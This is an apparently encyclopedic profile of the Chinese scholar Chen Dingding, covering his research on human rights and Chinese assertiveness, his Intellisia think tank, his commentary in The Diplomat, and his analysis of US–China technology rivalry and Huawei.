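# Chen Dingding: international relations scholar, Intellisia founder and commentator on US–China technology rivalry

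## Education, doctorate and university posts in Chicago, Macau and Guangzhou

Chen Dingding (陈定定, born 1975) is a Chinese political scientist who studies China's foreign policy and its relations with the United States. He is a professor of international relations at Jinan University in Guangzhou, in southern China, and publishes in English as Dingding Chen. Readers abroad know him mostly for his commentary, especially in The Diplomat, an English-language magazine on Asia-Pacific affairs, and for founding the Intellisia Institute, a think tank in Guangzhou. He began his academic career by studying the place of human rights in Chinese policy.

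Chen took a bachelor's degree in international economics at Renmin University of China in Beijing, then a master's and a doctorate in political science at the University of Chicago, which awarded the doctorate in 2007. While completing the doctorate, he was a visiting instructor in Dartmouth College's government department in 2005–06 and held a fellowship at Harvard in 2006–07. The Harvard fellowship was at the Olin Institute for Strategic Studies, according to *Dingding Chen*, a biographical note from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank where he is a non-resident fellow. He also held a China and the World Program fellowship at Princeton. GPPi gives no year for it, though the gap between the doctorate and his next post would fit. He was an assistant professor of government and public administration at the University of Macau from 2009 to 2016, then moved to Jinan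 University in Guangzhou.

Published biographies differ on where Chen works, mostly because some are old. GPPi's biography places him in Macau, but it also describes a 2016 book as forthcoming. The entry on him in *Notes on contributors*, from a scholarly collection, matches GPPi's wording almost line for line, so both probably come from one text and are not independent evidence. ChinaFile's *Chen Dingding*, updated in February 2019, lists him as a professor of international relations at Jinan University. The Diplomat's *Dingding Chen* adds that he is associate dean of Jinan's Institute for 21st Century Silk Road Studies. These two agree on the professorship, but such notes usually come from the person they describe and are weak evidence that he still holds the deanship.

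A second discrepancy concerns the International Studies Association, the main scholarly body in his field. Some summaries of his career list him as its vice-president from 2014 to 2018 alongside its presidents, which makes the post look like the association's second-highest office. The Diplomat limits the title to the Asia Pacific region, and that narrower version is the one to use.

Chen has also translated American books on war and strategy into Chinese. They include Graham Allison's *Destined for War*, about the danger that China's rise will lead to war with the United States, and Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight*.

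### The thesis: who changed China's human rights policy?

Chen's Chicago thesis was titled *Transformation from within: Chinese Agency and International Human Rights Norms, 1978–2005*. In this literature, a norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave, such as that a government should not torture prisoners. The Chinese government clearly changed how it dealt with such standards over those years, and Chen asked whether outside pressure or Chinese actors themselves had brought about the change.

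Before 1949 the Communist Party used the term "human rights" against its rival, the Kuomintang. After taking power it replaced the term with "citizen's rights" and "people's rights", according to Carnegie Council's *A Brief History of the Modern Human Rights Discourse in China* (1995). In Communist theory the working people were already the masters, so they had no obvious need for human rights. In 1991 Beijing issued a white paper on human rights. Decoding China's *Human Rights*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese political terms, describes the white paper as a shift from rejecting human rights as "bourgeois" to accepting them partially and reluctantly. China has since ratified six of the nine core human rights conventions, while maintaining that the rights to subsistence and development come first. In 2004 it added the protection of human rights to its constitution, according to The China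 Story's *Human Rights 人权*.

Most accounts held that Chinese leaders took up the language of human rights under foreign pressure, because refusing to use it had become too damaging. The dates make this plausible. In June 1989 the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, Western governments condemned China, and the white paper followed two years later. If this explanation is right, the change should start in 1989 or soon after, and the leaders need not have believed what they were saying.

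The domestic explanation starts earlier, with the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when Mao Zedong turned mobs and then the state against supposed class enemies. Many of the officials who ran China after 1978 had been victims, so they had their own reasons to want some limit on arbitrary persecution, regardless of foreign opinion.

Chen favoured a domestic explanation, with qualifications, in *Explaining China's Changing Discourse on Human Rights, 1978–2004* (2005), an article in *Asian Perspective*. It covers almost the same years as the thesis and came out two years earlier, so it is a close guide to his thinking, though the finished thesis may differ. He examined official documents and state law from 1978 on. He agreed that external pressure played an important part in both discourse and policy, but argued that Western criticism, particularly since 1989, could not adequately account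 for the changes. In his view, the government laid the groundwork for them by reflecting on China's past, especially the Cultural Revolution, which altered how it thought about rights. He also argued that the leadership had, to a limited degree, already internalised some aspects of international human rights norms, meaning that it followed them because it thought them right rather than to avoid a penalty or gain a reward.

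The article contains one claim about where the change came from and another about how deep it went, and either could be true without the other.

The chronology supports the claim about origins well. Taru Salmenkari studied a debate about human rights that ran in China's official press in 1979–80, the first since the Cultural Revolution. China had joined the United Nations only in 1971 and had faced relatively little pressure to state its position in international forums. Yet the debate introduced some of the basic conceptions that official discourse went on using, so an explanation that begins with Tiananmen starts ten years too late. The debate does not prove that the Cultural Revolution was the cause, and an official press can discuss human rights mainly to reject other people's conceptions of them.

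Pressure could still change Beijing's behaviour, at least abroad. China bought Sudan's oil, sold its government arms, and had abstained on nearly all the major Security Council resolutions on the humanitarian crisis in Sudan's Darfur region. As criticism mounted and activists threatened to boycott the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China appointed a special envoy and pushed Sudan to admit a joint African Union and UN force. This happened just after the period Chen's thesis covers, and it concerns foreign policy, not the treatment of Chinese citizens. It is also compatible with his position, since he never denied that pressure mattered, but it shows that self-reflection does not explain every shift.

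The claim about depth is much harder to establish from the documents and laws Chen used, because they show what a government wishes to put on record. A leadership that believed in a norm would write much the same documents as one that only professed it for convenience. The difference would appear in conduct, when keeping to the norm goes against the leadership's interests. By that test, later scholarship weighs against Chen's claim. *China and the Global Reach of Human Rights* describes official human rights rhetoric as omnipresent but finds no matching improvement in civil and political rights, and only a limited effect of treaty ratification on practice inside China. Gruffydd-Jones (2023), reviewing Rana Siu Inboden's book *China and the International Human Rights Regime, 1982–2017*, saw no more sign in it that Chinese officials had deeply absorbed human rights norms than there had been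 twenty years before.

Chen qualified his claim ("to a limited degree", "some aspects"), so none of this refutes him outright. But if there was some internalisation by 2004, it does not seem to have grown.

Inboden and Titus Chen, a political scientist in Taiwan who later edited a book with Chen Dingding, offered a more awkward alternative. In *China's Response to International Normative Pressure* (2012), they traced Beijing's behaviour to its idea of itself as a strong socialist state that puts economic output, material power and prestige first. Such a state joins the UN human rights system for strategic and diplomatic gains, and later endorses the norms that seem consistent with those goals. This explanation is also domestic and keeps the "Chinese agency" of the thesis title, but it does not require Beijing to have come to believe in the norms. It fits the gap between what China signs and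 what it does rather better than internalisation does.

### Engagement from abroad

The two Chens edited *International Engagement in China's Human Rights* (2016), a ten-chapter volume published by Routledge. It approaches the thesis question from the opposite direction, examining what foreign involvement has achieved. That involvement went beyond criticism, and contributors wrote about Nordic programmes for human rights education and outside actors in criminal justice reform. Elisa Nesossi considered whether human rights projects in China matter at all. In a chapter on the campaigns around the Beijing Olympics, Hsiao-chi Hsu assigned "naming and shaming" a limited role.

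According to the publisher's summary, Chen and Chen describe both growing international pressure since 1989 and the Chinese government's own realisation that it needed to do better. The book concludes that China's record has improved more than many people realise but that further improvements are needed. Chen Dingding wrote the last chapter, "International Engagement Matters". His 2005 article also allowed for outside influence, and the two positions are compatible, despite the apparent shift, if foreign help works best where someone inside the system already wants change. Later findings on civil and political rights leave the extent of the improvement in question.

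He also studied outside influence on individuals. In 2015 he and Donglin Han published a survey of Chinese students and scholars in the United States on whether living there led them to think China should pursue democracy. According to the abstract in GPPi's *Publications by Dingding Chen*, the results were mixed, though study abroad did change attitudes significantly. One difficulty with such a survey is that people who choose to study in America may already differ from those who stay at home.

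The same list includes an article from that March on democracy promotion, which Chen wrote with the human rights scholar Katrin Kinzelbach. Its summary describes authoritarian China as arguably the most powerful country blocking democracy today, and as withholding democratic rights from a fifth of humanity. Chen was teaching at a university in China at the time, and most of his colleagues there would not have signed such a blunt statement in English.

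### The dispute over an "assertive" China

Chen's most prominently published piece of scholarship is a letter. In 2010 China quarrelled publicly with the United States, Japan and South Korea, and journalists and academics came to agree that its foreign policy had turned assertive. Alastair Iain Johnston checked that belief against seven cases in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* He found that Chinese policy had not changed in some cases, had become more moderate in others, and in others was a predictable reaction to new circumstances. He found more assertive words and behaviour only in maritime disputes.

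Chen and Xiaoyu Pu responded to Johnston in *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), an exchange in the journal *International Security* published under all three names. They praised his study as the most comprehensive by a leading China scholar and welcomed its warning against overestimating the threat from China. But they argued that he had defined assertiveness too narrowly and so underestimated the significance of the change in China's foreign policy as a whole.

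Johnston had called diplomacy assertive only if it explicitly threatened to impose clearly higher costs on another actor than before. Chen and Pu distinguished offensive, defensive and constructive assertiveness. Jerdén (2014) explains the differences in *The Assertive China Narrative*. Constructive assertiveness means giving more support to solving common problems collectively. Defensive assertiveness is confrontational but responds to a change in another actor's behaviour. Offensive assertiveness then covers what most commentators had in mind, a high-handed China that starts the confrontation itself.

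Whether China had become more assertive therefore depends largely on what counts as assertive. Jerdén, who also thought Johnston's definition incomplete, gives two examples. When North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, Beijing was reluctant to criticise it. Observers called that assertive, although China had done no new harm to South Korea. A year later China declined to veto the NATO-led intervention in Libya, which arguably did the Gaddafi government great harm, but few people called that assertive.

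Unlike Chen and Pu, Jerdén defined assertiveness narrowly, as confrontation over issues that involve the United States and its partners. He counted a case as a change of policy only if China would have acted differently in a similar situation earlier. By that standard, one of Johnston's seven cases showed a clear change, three showed none, and three needed more comparison with the past. The clear change was China's response to American arms sales to Taiwan in January 2010, though the American companies that Beijing had singled out for sanctions expanded their business in China over the next two quarters. After making the missing comparisons and adding cases that Johnston had left out, Jerdén concluded that the evidence strongly challenged the idea of a new assertiveness.

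He still found Chen and Pu's three categories helpful, and they are. They make it possible to describe a China that does more in the world without assuming that it threatens more. But they also make "assertive" a much weaker accusation, since the label could apply both to a government that sends peacekeepers and to one that rams fishing boats. Agreeing that China has become more assertive in this wide sense therefore concedes very little to the people who were alarmed in 2010.

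Chen had already written on the subject in a 2011 article with Jianwei Wang about *tao guang yang hui*, the policy of keeping a low profile that China followed after Mao. Jerdén cites that article to describe the earlier policy from which China's new assertiveness supposedly departed. The debate has since moved on to Xi Jinping's China. David Kang and two co-authors argued in the same journal, *International Security*, that Washington's belief in an aggressive China is "dangerously wrong", and a critic in Asia Times replied that they had failed to prove their case.

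## Commentary in two languages and the founding of Intellisia, from 2014

Chen began writing for The Diplomat in March 2014, soon after the exchange with Johnston. His first article was titled "The World Needs China's Leadership". According to its summary on The Diplomat's author page, a more stable and prosperous world needs a China that is "more active and assertive in global affairs". Chen had made the same argument for constructive assertiveness in his letter with Pu in *International Security*, and was now making it to a more general audience.

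By August, Chen was responding to President Barack Obama, who had told the *New York Times* that the Chinese "have been free riders for the last 30 years" while the United States carried the burden of international security. Chen's article was titled "China Is No International Security Free Rider", and its summary line on The Diplomat's author page calls China's "less militarist approach" a good thing. That does not quite answer Obama's charge, since a peaceful country can still leave security work to others. *When it Comes to Nonproliferation, China Has Been a 'Free Rider'* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made the same complaint about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

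A month later Chen wrote two articles urging Beijing to send troops to fight the Islamic State group in Iraq, where he thought China had more to gain than to lose. This was a better answer to Obama, though it was hard to reconcile with the restraint Chen had just praised. Beijing never sent the troops. The free-rider charge has since faded, largely because Washington began to worry that China was doing too much abroad.

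### The exchange with David Shambaugh

On 6 March 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David Shambaugh, a China specialist at George Washington University who had until then been cautious about predicting the end of Communist rule. Shambaugh (2015), in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, now wrote that the endgame had begun and had "progressed further than many think". He offered five indications:

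- Wealthy Chinese were preparing to leave. In a 2014 poll of 393 millionaires and billionaires, 64% were emigrating or planning to.
- Xi Jinping had greatly intensified repression since taking office in 2012, which a confident government would not need to do.
- Even loyalists were going through the motions. At the Central Party School's bookshop, Shambaugh asked how a pamphlet by Xi was selling, and the clerk told him they gave it away.
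- Corruption had roots in one-party rule itself, so no campaign could eliminate it, and Xi's campaign looked partly like a purge of a former leader's allies.
- The economy was stuck, because state firms and local officials were blocking the reforms that Xi had announced in 2013.

Shambaugh argued that only political reform could repair these cracks and that Xi did not want any. Shambaugh expected the party's demise to be "protracted, messy and violent" and did not rule out a coup.

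Chen replied four days later with *Sorry, America* (2015) in *The National Interest*, an American foreign policy magazine, answering the five points in turn. Most of the rich who emigrated still did business in China, he wrote, and many of those moving assets abroad were dodging corruption charges. He said repression had not changed much since Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, was in power, and that officials had always looked bored. He called corruption serious but said the campaign against it was working because the public supported it. He thought only the slowing economy deserved serious consideration, and his argument was strongest on that point.

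Slow growth would bring down the party only if several things happened in succession. First, the slowdown would have to hurt badly. Chen thought this depended on how the losses were distributed, since ordinary Chinese resented inequality more than scarcity. The grievances would then have to turn against the regime itself and not only against local abuses. He thought this unlikely while the government was seen to tackle corruption, pollution and injustice, because its legitimacy no longer rested on growth alone. Finally, an opposition would have to be strong enough to win, and he saw neither a popular movement nor a Chinese Gorbachev. Shambaugh had not shown that any of these steps would follow from the one before.

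More than eleven years later, the party still governs China and Xi still leads it. Chen's doubts about the chain have also held up under fairly difficult conditions. A long property slump began in 2021, and in November 2022 protests against Covid restrictions spread to several cities, where some demonstrators called on Xi to step down. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, and the protests did not become a movement against the regime.

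Shambaugh had given no date. In an interview a year later, which the rights group ChinaAid reposted, he said that by "endgame" he had meant a protracted decline. A claim that vague is hard to refute. But he had also written of a "final phase", and that is a weak warning when no end is in sight after a decade.

Chen's argument is weaker on repression. Arthur Kroeber, who analyses the Chinese economy, agreed with him about the outcome in a debate that ChinaFile hosted that month, but called the crackdown on free expression "deeply distressing". He argued that a crackdown can express confidence as easily as fear. Kroeber therefore accepted Shambaugh's facts and disputed only what he inferred from them, which is a stronger position than Chen's claim that little had changed. Chen also wrote that Xi was "proceeding steadily" with political reform, but in 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term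 limit on the presidency.

He ended by asking why Western analysts kept making such predictions, and suggested that a strong authoritarian China frightened them and contradicted their theories. In the ChinaFile debate, the journalist Howard French complained that too many of Shambaugh's critics were questioning his motives instead of his evidence. Chen was politer than most, and had addressed the evidence before turning to motives. He conceded that China's political system needed to become more open and democratic, and predicted that it would "someday". Until then, he expected "a mighty, confident, assertive, and authoritarian China" to be around for quite a while, a forecast that has held.

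### Intellisia and the meaning of "independent"

In June 2015 Chen wrote an article on China's new soft power. According to the summary line on The Diplomat's author page, he saw that power in the country's "new type of think tanks" and no longer in the Confucius Institutes, the state-backed language centres abroad. The party leadership and the government had used the phrase that January in a joint plan for a "new type of think tank with Chinese characteristics".

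Chen then founded his own think tank, the Intellisia Institute, in Guangzhou. Its founding is usually dated to 2016, though LICC's *Intellisia Research Institute* (2024), a profile on a Shenzhen district government website, gives 2015. The institute's Chinese name, 海国图智 (Haiguo tuzhi), is a pun on the title of the *Haiguo tuzhi* (海国图志), a famous illustrated account of foreign countries. The scholar Wei Yuan compiled the book after China lost the First Opium War, to help his compatriots understand the powers they faced. The institute's name replaces the last character, 志 ("record"), with 智 ("wisdom"), which sounds the same and is also the first character of the Chinese word for think tank.

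LICC describes a "new type of independent social think tank" that aims to give the Chinese public and policymakers impartial policy analysis. The institute's subjects include international politics, economics, security and national strategy, and its output includes research reports and academic guidance. It has an academic committee, a board and a director who draws on young scholars in China and abroad. It came fifth in a 2018 list of Chinese social think tanks. It also sells advice to governments, companies and individuals. LICC does not give the institute's budget, donors or staff numbers, so its funding is undocumented apart from those three kinds of client.

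Intellisia's closest institutional tie is through Chen, a professor at a public university. In August 2020 Jinan University's news site reported that Chen Qiuyan, head of Guangdong province's foreign affairs office, had led a visit to Intellisia "to guide its work" (指导工作). Chinese officials routinely use this phrase for visits to bodies under them. It suggests that the office ranked above Intellisia, but does not prove that it sets the institute's research agenda.

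A classification by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, helps explain what "independent" can mean here. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* distinguishes three kinds of Chinese think tank. Official ones are units of the party or state, and semi-official ones belong to bodies such as universities. "Civil" ones, which would include a "social think tank", belong to no public organisation and have no institutional funding, so many take commercial work. They also have the least direct influence on policy.

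Even a civil think tank needs a sponsor. Under rules introduced in 2017, the sponsor, a government unit or a social science federation, reviews the think tank's activities, including its seminars, foreign exchanges, personnel and "ideological and political work". If the sponsor withdraws, the think tank can lose its legal registration. In 2019, the authorities forced the Unirule Institute of Economics, one of China's best-regarded independent think tanks, to close.

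Wu Guoguang (2025) is blunter about foreign policy institutes. In *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, he calls many of those that look non-governmental "white glove" institutions, meaning fronts for the party-state. He says they have little political autonomy but do have "guided autonomy" when they supply background on foreign countries and propose specific policies. Wu is describing a system, and nothing in the record shows that Intellisia is a front. "Guided autonomy" fits it better, since an institute like this one can choose its topics and clients and tell officials that a policy is failing, so long as it does not question who makes the policy.

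Chen's own articles suggest where that line runs. He has called for major reform of Chinese foreign policy, told Beijing to respect market forces after the 2015 stock market crash, and argued that Xi's state visit to Washington that year had gone worse than people thought. He has stayed close to the official position on party rule and territory. In 2014 he advised Hong Kong's democrats to accept Beijing's election plan and predicted that Taiwan's Sunflower Movement, a student-led protest against a trade pact with China, would fail. The main exception is the 2015 article with Kinzelbach on China as a blocker of democracy, which he published from Macau before Intellisia existed.

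### How often he writes, and with whom

Some accounts call Chen a weekly contributor to The Diplomat, but the magazine's list of his articles supports this only for the early years. The table's pre-2019 figures are estimates based on the length of that list.

| Period | Articles | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to December 2016 | about 100 | 10 days |
| 2017 and 2018 | 14 at most | 7 weeks or more |
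| 2019 | 12 | 1 month |
| 2020 | 7 | 7 weeks |
| 2021 | 11 | 5 weeks |
| January to mid-July 2022 | 6 | 1 month |

In the spring of 2015, The Diplomat listed twelve articles by Chen in three months. He published less often after he moved to Guangzhou and had an institute to run.

Chen wrote nearly all the early articles alone, but 22 of the 36 from 2019 to July 2022 have co-authors. Junyang Hu co-wrote six of the eight joint articles The Diplomat published in 2019, and Chen's name usually came first. In 2021, the other writer's name came first on eight of the nine joint articles. Those first-named writers included Xirui Li, Bu Le and Mengzhen Xia. Chen seems to have been helping younger scholars get published, but the list does not give affiliations, so it does not show which of them worked at Intellisia. A view in a later joint article may be as much the co-author's as his.

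The magazine also has a paid consultancy, Diplomat Risk Intelligence, which offers clients access to Chen as one of its experts.

### Recurring positions

Many of the articles reject worries about China that were common in the West. Examples include "Relax, China's Island-Building in the South China Sea Is No Threat" (2015), "Sorry, There's No 'Cult of Personality' in China" (2016) and "Actually, China Is Not Building a 'Great Wall of Self-Isolation'" (2016). Some of these denials have held up better than others. The summary line of the island-building article describes China's activities as "peaceful and defensive in nature", but within about three years China had put missiles on several of the islands.

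In May 2019 Chen and Hu responded to Kiron Skinner, head of policy planning at the US State Department until that summer, who had described the contest with China as "a fight with a really different civilization". Her remark recalled Samuel Huntington's theory that conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures more than between states or ideologies. In *No, There Is No US-China 'Clash of Civilizations'* (2019), Chen and Hu called the theory somewhat too simple for modern society and worried that Washington might turn it into policy. Western critics also disliked the remark. The German Marshall Fund's *Is Trump's Trade War with China a Civilizational Conflict?* judged Skinner "neither original nor accurate".

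Chen usually attributes the rivalry to American fear rather than to differences between civilisations. He raised this in a 2016 article on the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and a ruling one tend to slide into war. According to the summary line on The Diplomat's author page, people talked a great deal about China's assertiveness, but the role of US fear also needed considering. In a later podcast for Carnegie China, also carried by ChinaFile, he attributed worsening relations to the Trump administration's trade policies and to a growing American consensus that policy towards China needed rethinking.

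He explained "wolf warrior" diplomacy in much the same way. Journalists took the name from a series of Chinese action films and used it for the combative style that some Chinese diplomats adopted, most visibly during the pandemic. In *Is China Really Embracing 'Wolf Warrior' Diplomacy?* (2020), Chen called the behaviour "a counter-attack in a specific situation". He wrote that American hawks had spread misinformation about China and that the White House adviser Peter Navarro was still talking about the "China virus". In the terms of Chen's 2014 letter, this was defensive assertiveness. His explanation was also close to Beijing's. Wang Yi, then foreign minister, had said in May 2020 that China would never pick a fight but would push back against deliberate insults.

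Chen added that the style was not a new normal. He was at least partly wrong, because it outlasted the Trump administration, which he thought had provoked it. But his explanation still fits the best-known later case. At talks in Alaska in March 2021, the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi rebuked his American hosts at length in front of the cameras after they had opened by criticising China.

His position on Ukraine is harder to determine. In 2014, after Russia took Crimea, he rejected the argument that the crisis was a huge opportunity for Beijing. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, he and three other scholars set out four scenarios for relations between China and the European Union, and he wrote with Masoud Kavoossi about the war's effects on Asia's economies. Judging by their summaries on The Diplomat's author page, both articles concern the war's consequences, and neither summary assigns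 blame for the war or recommends a policy to Beijing.

### Two forecasts

Chen takes prediction more seriously than most commentators do. In 2014 he published a book in Chinese on forecasting in international relations, and in *The Top 5 Accomplishments of Chinese Diplomacy in 2015* (2015) he revisited his predictions from a year earlier.

On 1 April 2017 he told readers to expect a positive first meeting between Donald Trump and Xi at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, followed by "uncertainties", according to the summary line on The Diplomat's author page. The meeting a few days later was cordial and produced a 100-day plan for trade talks. He was right, but leaders usually want a first summit to go well, and "uncertainties" would have covered almost anything that came afterwards, including the trade war that began in 2018.

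His forecast of June 2020 was much bolder. In a three-part series, *Why a US-China Détente Is Coming in 2021* (2020), he argued that Joe Biden, if elected, would be more rational and pragmatic than Trump and would bring back experienced China specialists from the Obama years. He expected domestic problems to occupy Biden, so American economic and technological pressure was "bound to be weakened to a considerable extent". The third part argued that governments recovering from the pandemic would focus on domestic matters, and that Washington would struggle to find partners willing to spend resources on containing China. The series concluded more cautiously than its title suggests, advising readers to view the possibility of a détente "cautiously and optimistically".

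Biden won, but no détente came in 2021. He kept Trump's tariffs. In March the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada imposed coordinated sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and in September Washington, London and Canberra announced the AUKUS defence pact. Chen had partly anticipated this cooperation, since the second part of the series notes Biden's preference for working through allies. But the forecast in the third part depended on those allies not joining him.

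He adjusted fairly quickly, writing in November 2020 that the rivalry was here to stay. By May 2021, according to the summary line on The Diplomat's author page, he and Ge Jianhao saw no major change in Biden's China policy but "still hope for a stabilized relationship". In January 2022 he listed managing "deteriorating" relations with Washington as China's most important foreign policy challenge.

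### Books and translations for Chinese readers

In 2019 World Affairs Press in Beijing published Chen's 让世界读懂中国 (*Help the World Understand China*). An article with the same headline on the Chinese portal Sohu introduced him as the founder of a new-type think tank and a columnist for an American magazine. The book may have grown out of his columns, but the shared title is the only evidence for this. The title also echoes Xi's instruction to "tell China's story well", which MERICS says is now a task Beijing sets for think tanks. Chen had been explaining China to foreigners for five years by then, and may have shared the government's aim without acting on its orders.

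Other books give Chinese readers information from abroad. One from 2017 presents foreign think tanks' views of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, the regional forum.

The translations do the same on a larger scale. In *Destined for War*, Allison examined sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. Lebow classified the motives behind wars since 1648 in *Why Nations Fight* and found that states had fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. In the third book, *The Grand Strategy of the Byzantine Empire*, Edward Luttwak argued that the Byzantines outlasted the western Roman empire by centuries because they preferred diplomacy, bribes and alliances to decisive battles, and tried not to destroy an enemy they might later need as an ally.

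## Technology rivalry and artificial intelligence, from 2019

In March 2019, eight months into the US–China trade war, Chen and Hengyi Yang wrote about artificial intelligence at the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings of China's legislature and its top political advisory body. Their article's title, *China's 2019 'Two Sessions' and the Statement of Artificial Intelligence Ambitions* (2019), presents the meetings as a declaration of national aims. Premier Li Keqiang's work report gave some support to that view, saying the government wanted to use AI to "accelerate China into a manufacturing powerhouse", according to TechNode's *How China's Two Sessions offer glimpse into tech policy priorities* (2019). Business leaders at the meetings had more varied concerns. Zhou Hongyi, who runs a security company, wanted a "national defense system" for cybersecurity. Li Yanhong, head of the search company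 Baidu, submitted proposals on AI ethics, intelligent transport and electronic medical records, as Zhang (2019) reported in *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions*.

### Huawei before the sanctions

Chen next wrote about Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, in *Huawei's Long Road to Global Tech Leadership*, published on 2 May 2019. He gave the company "a great chance" of leading the sector someday, though it still had far to go. He credited its heavy investment in research, which took up more than 10% of its revenue and 45% of its workforce. He put the research staff at "over 8000", which must be a mistake for 80,000, since Huawei had about 180,000 employees. The company was offering 5G networks at competitive prices and had signed memoranda with wireless providers in at least eight European countries.

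He also praised Huawei's ownership, writing that the employees owned the whole company, which kept it independent and gave them a reason to work efficiently and monitor management. Two weeks earlier, Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke had argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that the employees held only a contractual claim on profits, while a trade union committee owned nearly all of the holding company. Chen did not address their argument.

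Chen saw Huawei's weaknesses as a shortage of managers with international experience, barriers to foreign markets, trade discrimination and technical standards, all of which affect sales. He did not discuss its supply chain, although its products depended on American chips and software, and on foreign chip factories that used American equipment. About two weeks after the article appeared, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Chen could have foreseen this, because in 2018 a similar American order had brought ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, close to collapse within weeks.

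### Are fears about Chinese standards overblown?

In 2020 Chen co-edited a Chinese-language book, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance*. The title shows that he was treating AI as an international policy question well before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what the book recommended. His position on technical standards, one part of that question, is much clearer.

Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together, such as the rules phones follow to connect to a mobile network. A company whose patent is needed to meet a standard can collect royalties from everyone who makes products that meet it.

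*Should the West Fear China's Increasing Role in Technical Standard Setting?* (Li and Chen, 2021) begins with the facts that worried Western governments. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of committee secretariats China held rose by 73% at the International Organization for Standardization and by 67% at the International Electrotechnical Commission. Chinese nationals had led both bodies and the UN's telecommunication agency. By September 2019, China had standards agreements with 52 countries or regions.

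Critics said China used its domestic standards to push down the royalties it paid to foreign patent holders. Li and Chen replied that few of these standards had caught on, because ministries issued inconsistent ones and exporters preferred those that foreign customers recognised. Chinese companies were also starting to profit from their own patents. Huawei expected $1.2–1.3 billion in licensing revenue for 2019–2021 and had announced a maximum fee of $2.50 per 5G phone.

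They conceded that China used standards to protect its industries, but said others did so too. In the 1980s Europe adopted its own specification for high-definition television, which made it harder for Japanese companies to enter the market. They answered the complaint that the state ran everything from the top by saying that European governments had helped the GSM mobile standard succeed. They also cited Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on Chinese business, who found that officials rarely attended meetings of one Chinese working group they oversaw.

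The reply about royalties is the best of these, because it explains why a government might announce a standard that few people use. The European precedent shows that China is not unusual, but that does not help a company shut out of the Chinese market. Officials who skip meetings can still control funding and approvals. The weakest passage concerns Beijing's preference for negotiation between governments over forums that include companies and civil society. Li and Chen wrote that this preference did not mean China opposed the wider forums, but they gave no example of Beijing supporting a role for civil society.

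Western specialists have reached fairly similar conclusions. *The tech standards that shape the future*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, found that the West still dominated international standards work and that a politically motivated standard would struggle to spread without real technical or economic advantages. But it advised the EU to watch China's role closely, including in AI and 5G. *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned against a "kneejerk reaction".

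*China's Standards 2035 Project Could Result in a Technological Cold War*, published in The Diplomat in September 2021, gave a more worrying account. According to the article, Chinese leaders see setting standards as the mark of a leading technological power and a way to gain geopolitical influence. This contradicts Li and Chen less than it seems to, because their best evidence is about which standards Beijing can get others to adopt, not its aims.

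Li and Chen ended by calling for more research on how far China "has been socialized into the existing world order". Chen had asked much the same question about human rights in his thesis, and the evidence here has the same limitation. Huawei's royalties show that it follows the patent rules when it profits from them, but give little indication of what it would do if it no longer did.

### What Huawei's profits showed

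In September 2021 Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, returned to China after nearly three years of detention in Canada on an American extradition request. Chen thought relations might warm in the short run but expected the long-term technology competition to be "tough", according to the summary line on The Diplomat's author page. He and Wang Lei developed this view in May 2022 in *Where Is China-US Technology Competition Going?*, Chen's most detailed available article on the subject.

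Chen and Wang began with the sanctions. The Entity List restricted what American companies could sell to Huawei. In May 2020 Washington extended the controls to foreign chipmakers, requiring those that used American equipment or software to get its approval before supplying Huawei. In August it tightened the rules again and added 38 more Huawei subsidiaries to the list. From 15 September, no one could supply Huawei with chips containing American technology without permission.

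They acknowledged that the sanctions had hurt Huawei, whose revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021, to 636.8 billion yuan. But its profit rose by more than 70%, to 113.7 billion yuan, and from this "steady growth in profits" they inferred that the United States had been unable to suppress the company's development. They linked Huawei's survival to its research spending, which reached a record 22.4% of revenue.

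The profit figure does not support that inference. Probably around half of Huawei's 2021 profit came from one-time gains on selling businesses, and sanctions had helped to force those sales. Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, in November 2020, partly because sanctions were cutting off the brand's supply of chips. In 2021 it also sold a server business that depended on Intel processors. Chen and Wang did not mention these sales. The research ratio is misleading too, since research spending rose by less than 1% in 2021 and the percentage jumped mainly because revenue had shrunk.

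Huawei's published results for the following years give a better test:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 |

Huawei's profit fell by more than two-thirds in 2022, and further gains from disposals inflated the 2023 figure. But revenue had almost returned to its 2020 level by 2024. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which the sanctions should have made very difficult. Chen and Wang were right that the company would recover, though the number they relied on was poor evidence for it.

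They had better evidence elsewhere in the article. Huawei was expanding in solar inverters and car components, for which it could make or buy the chips, and in cloud computing. It still led the world telecoms equipment market, with a 28.7% share in the third quarter of 2021.

### Partial decoupling and three expectations

Chen and Wang then turned from Huawei to the US and Chinese economies as a whole. They concluded that decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment or technology ties, would happen in particular fields while the economies stayed interdependent. China's trade with the United States had reached a record $755.6 billion in 2021 despite the tariffs. Sixteen American chip and related companies had sold $32 billion more to China that year than in 2019, a 46% rise.

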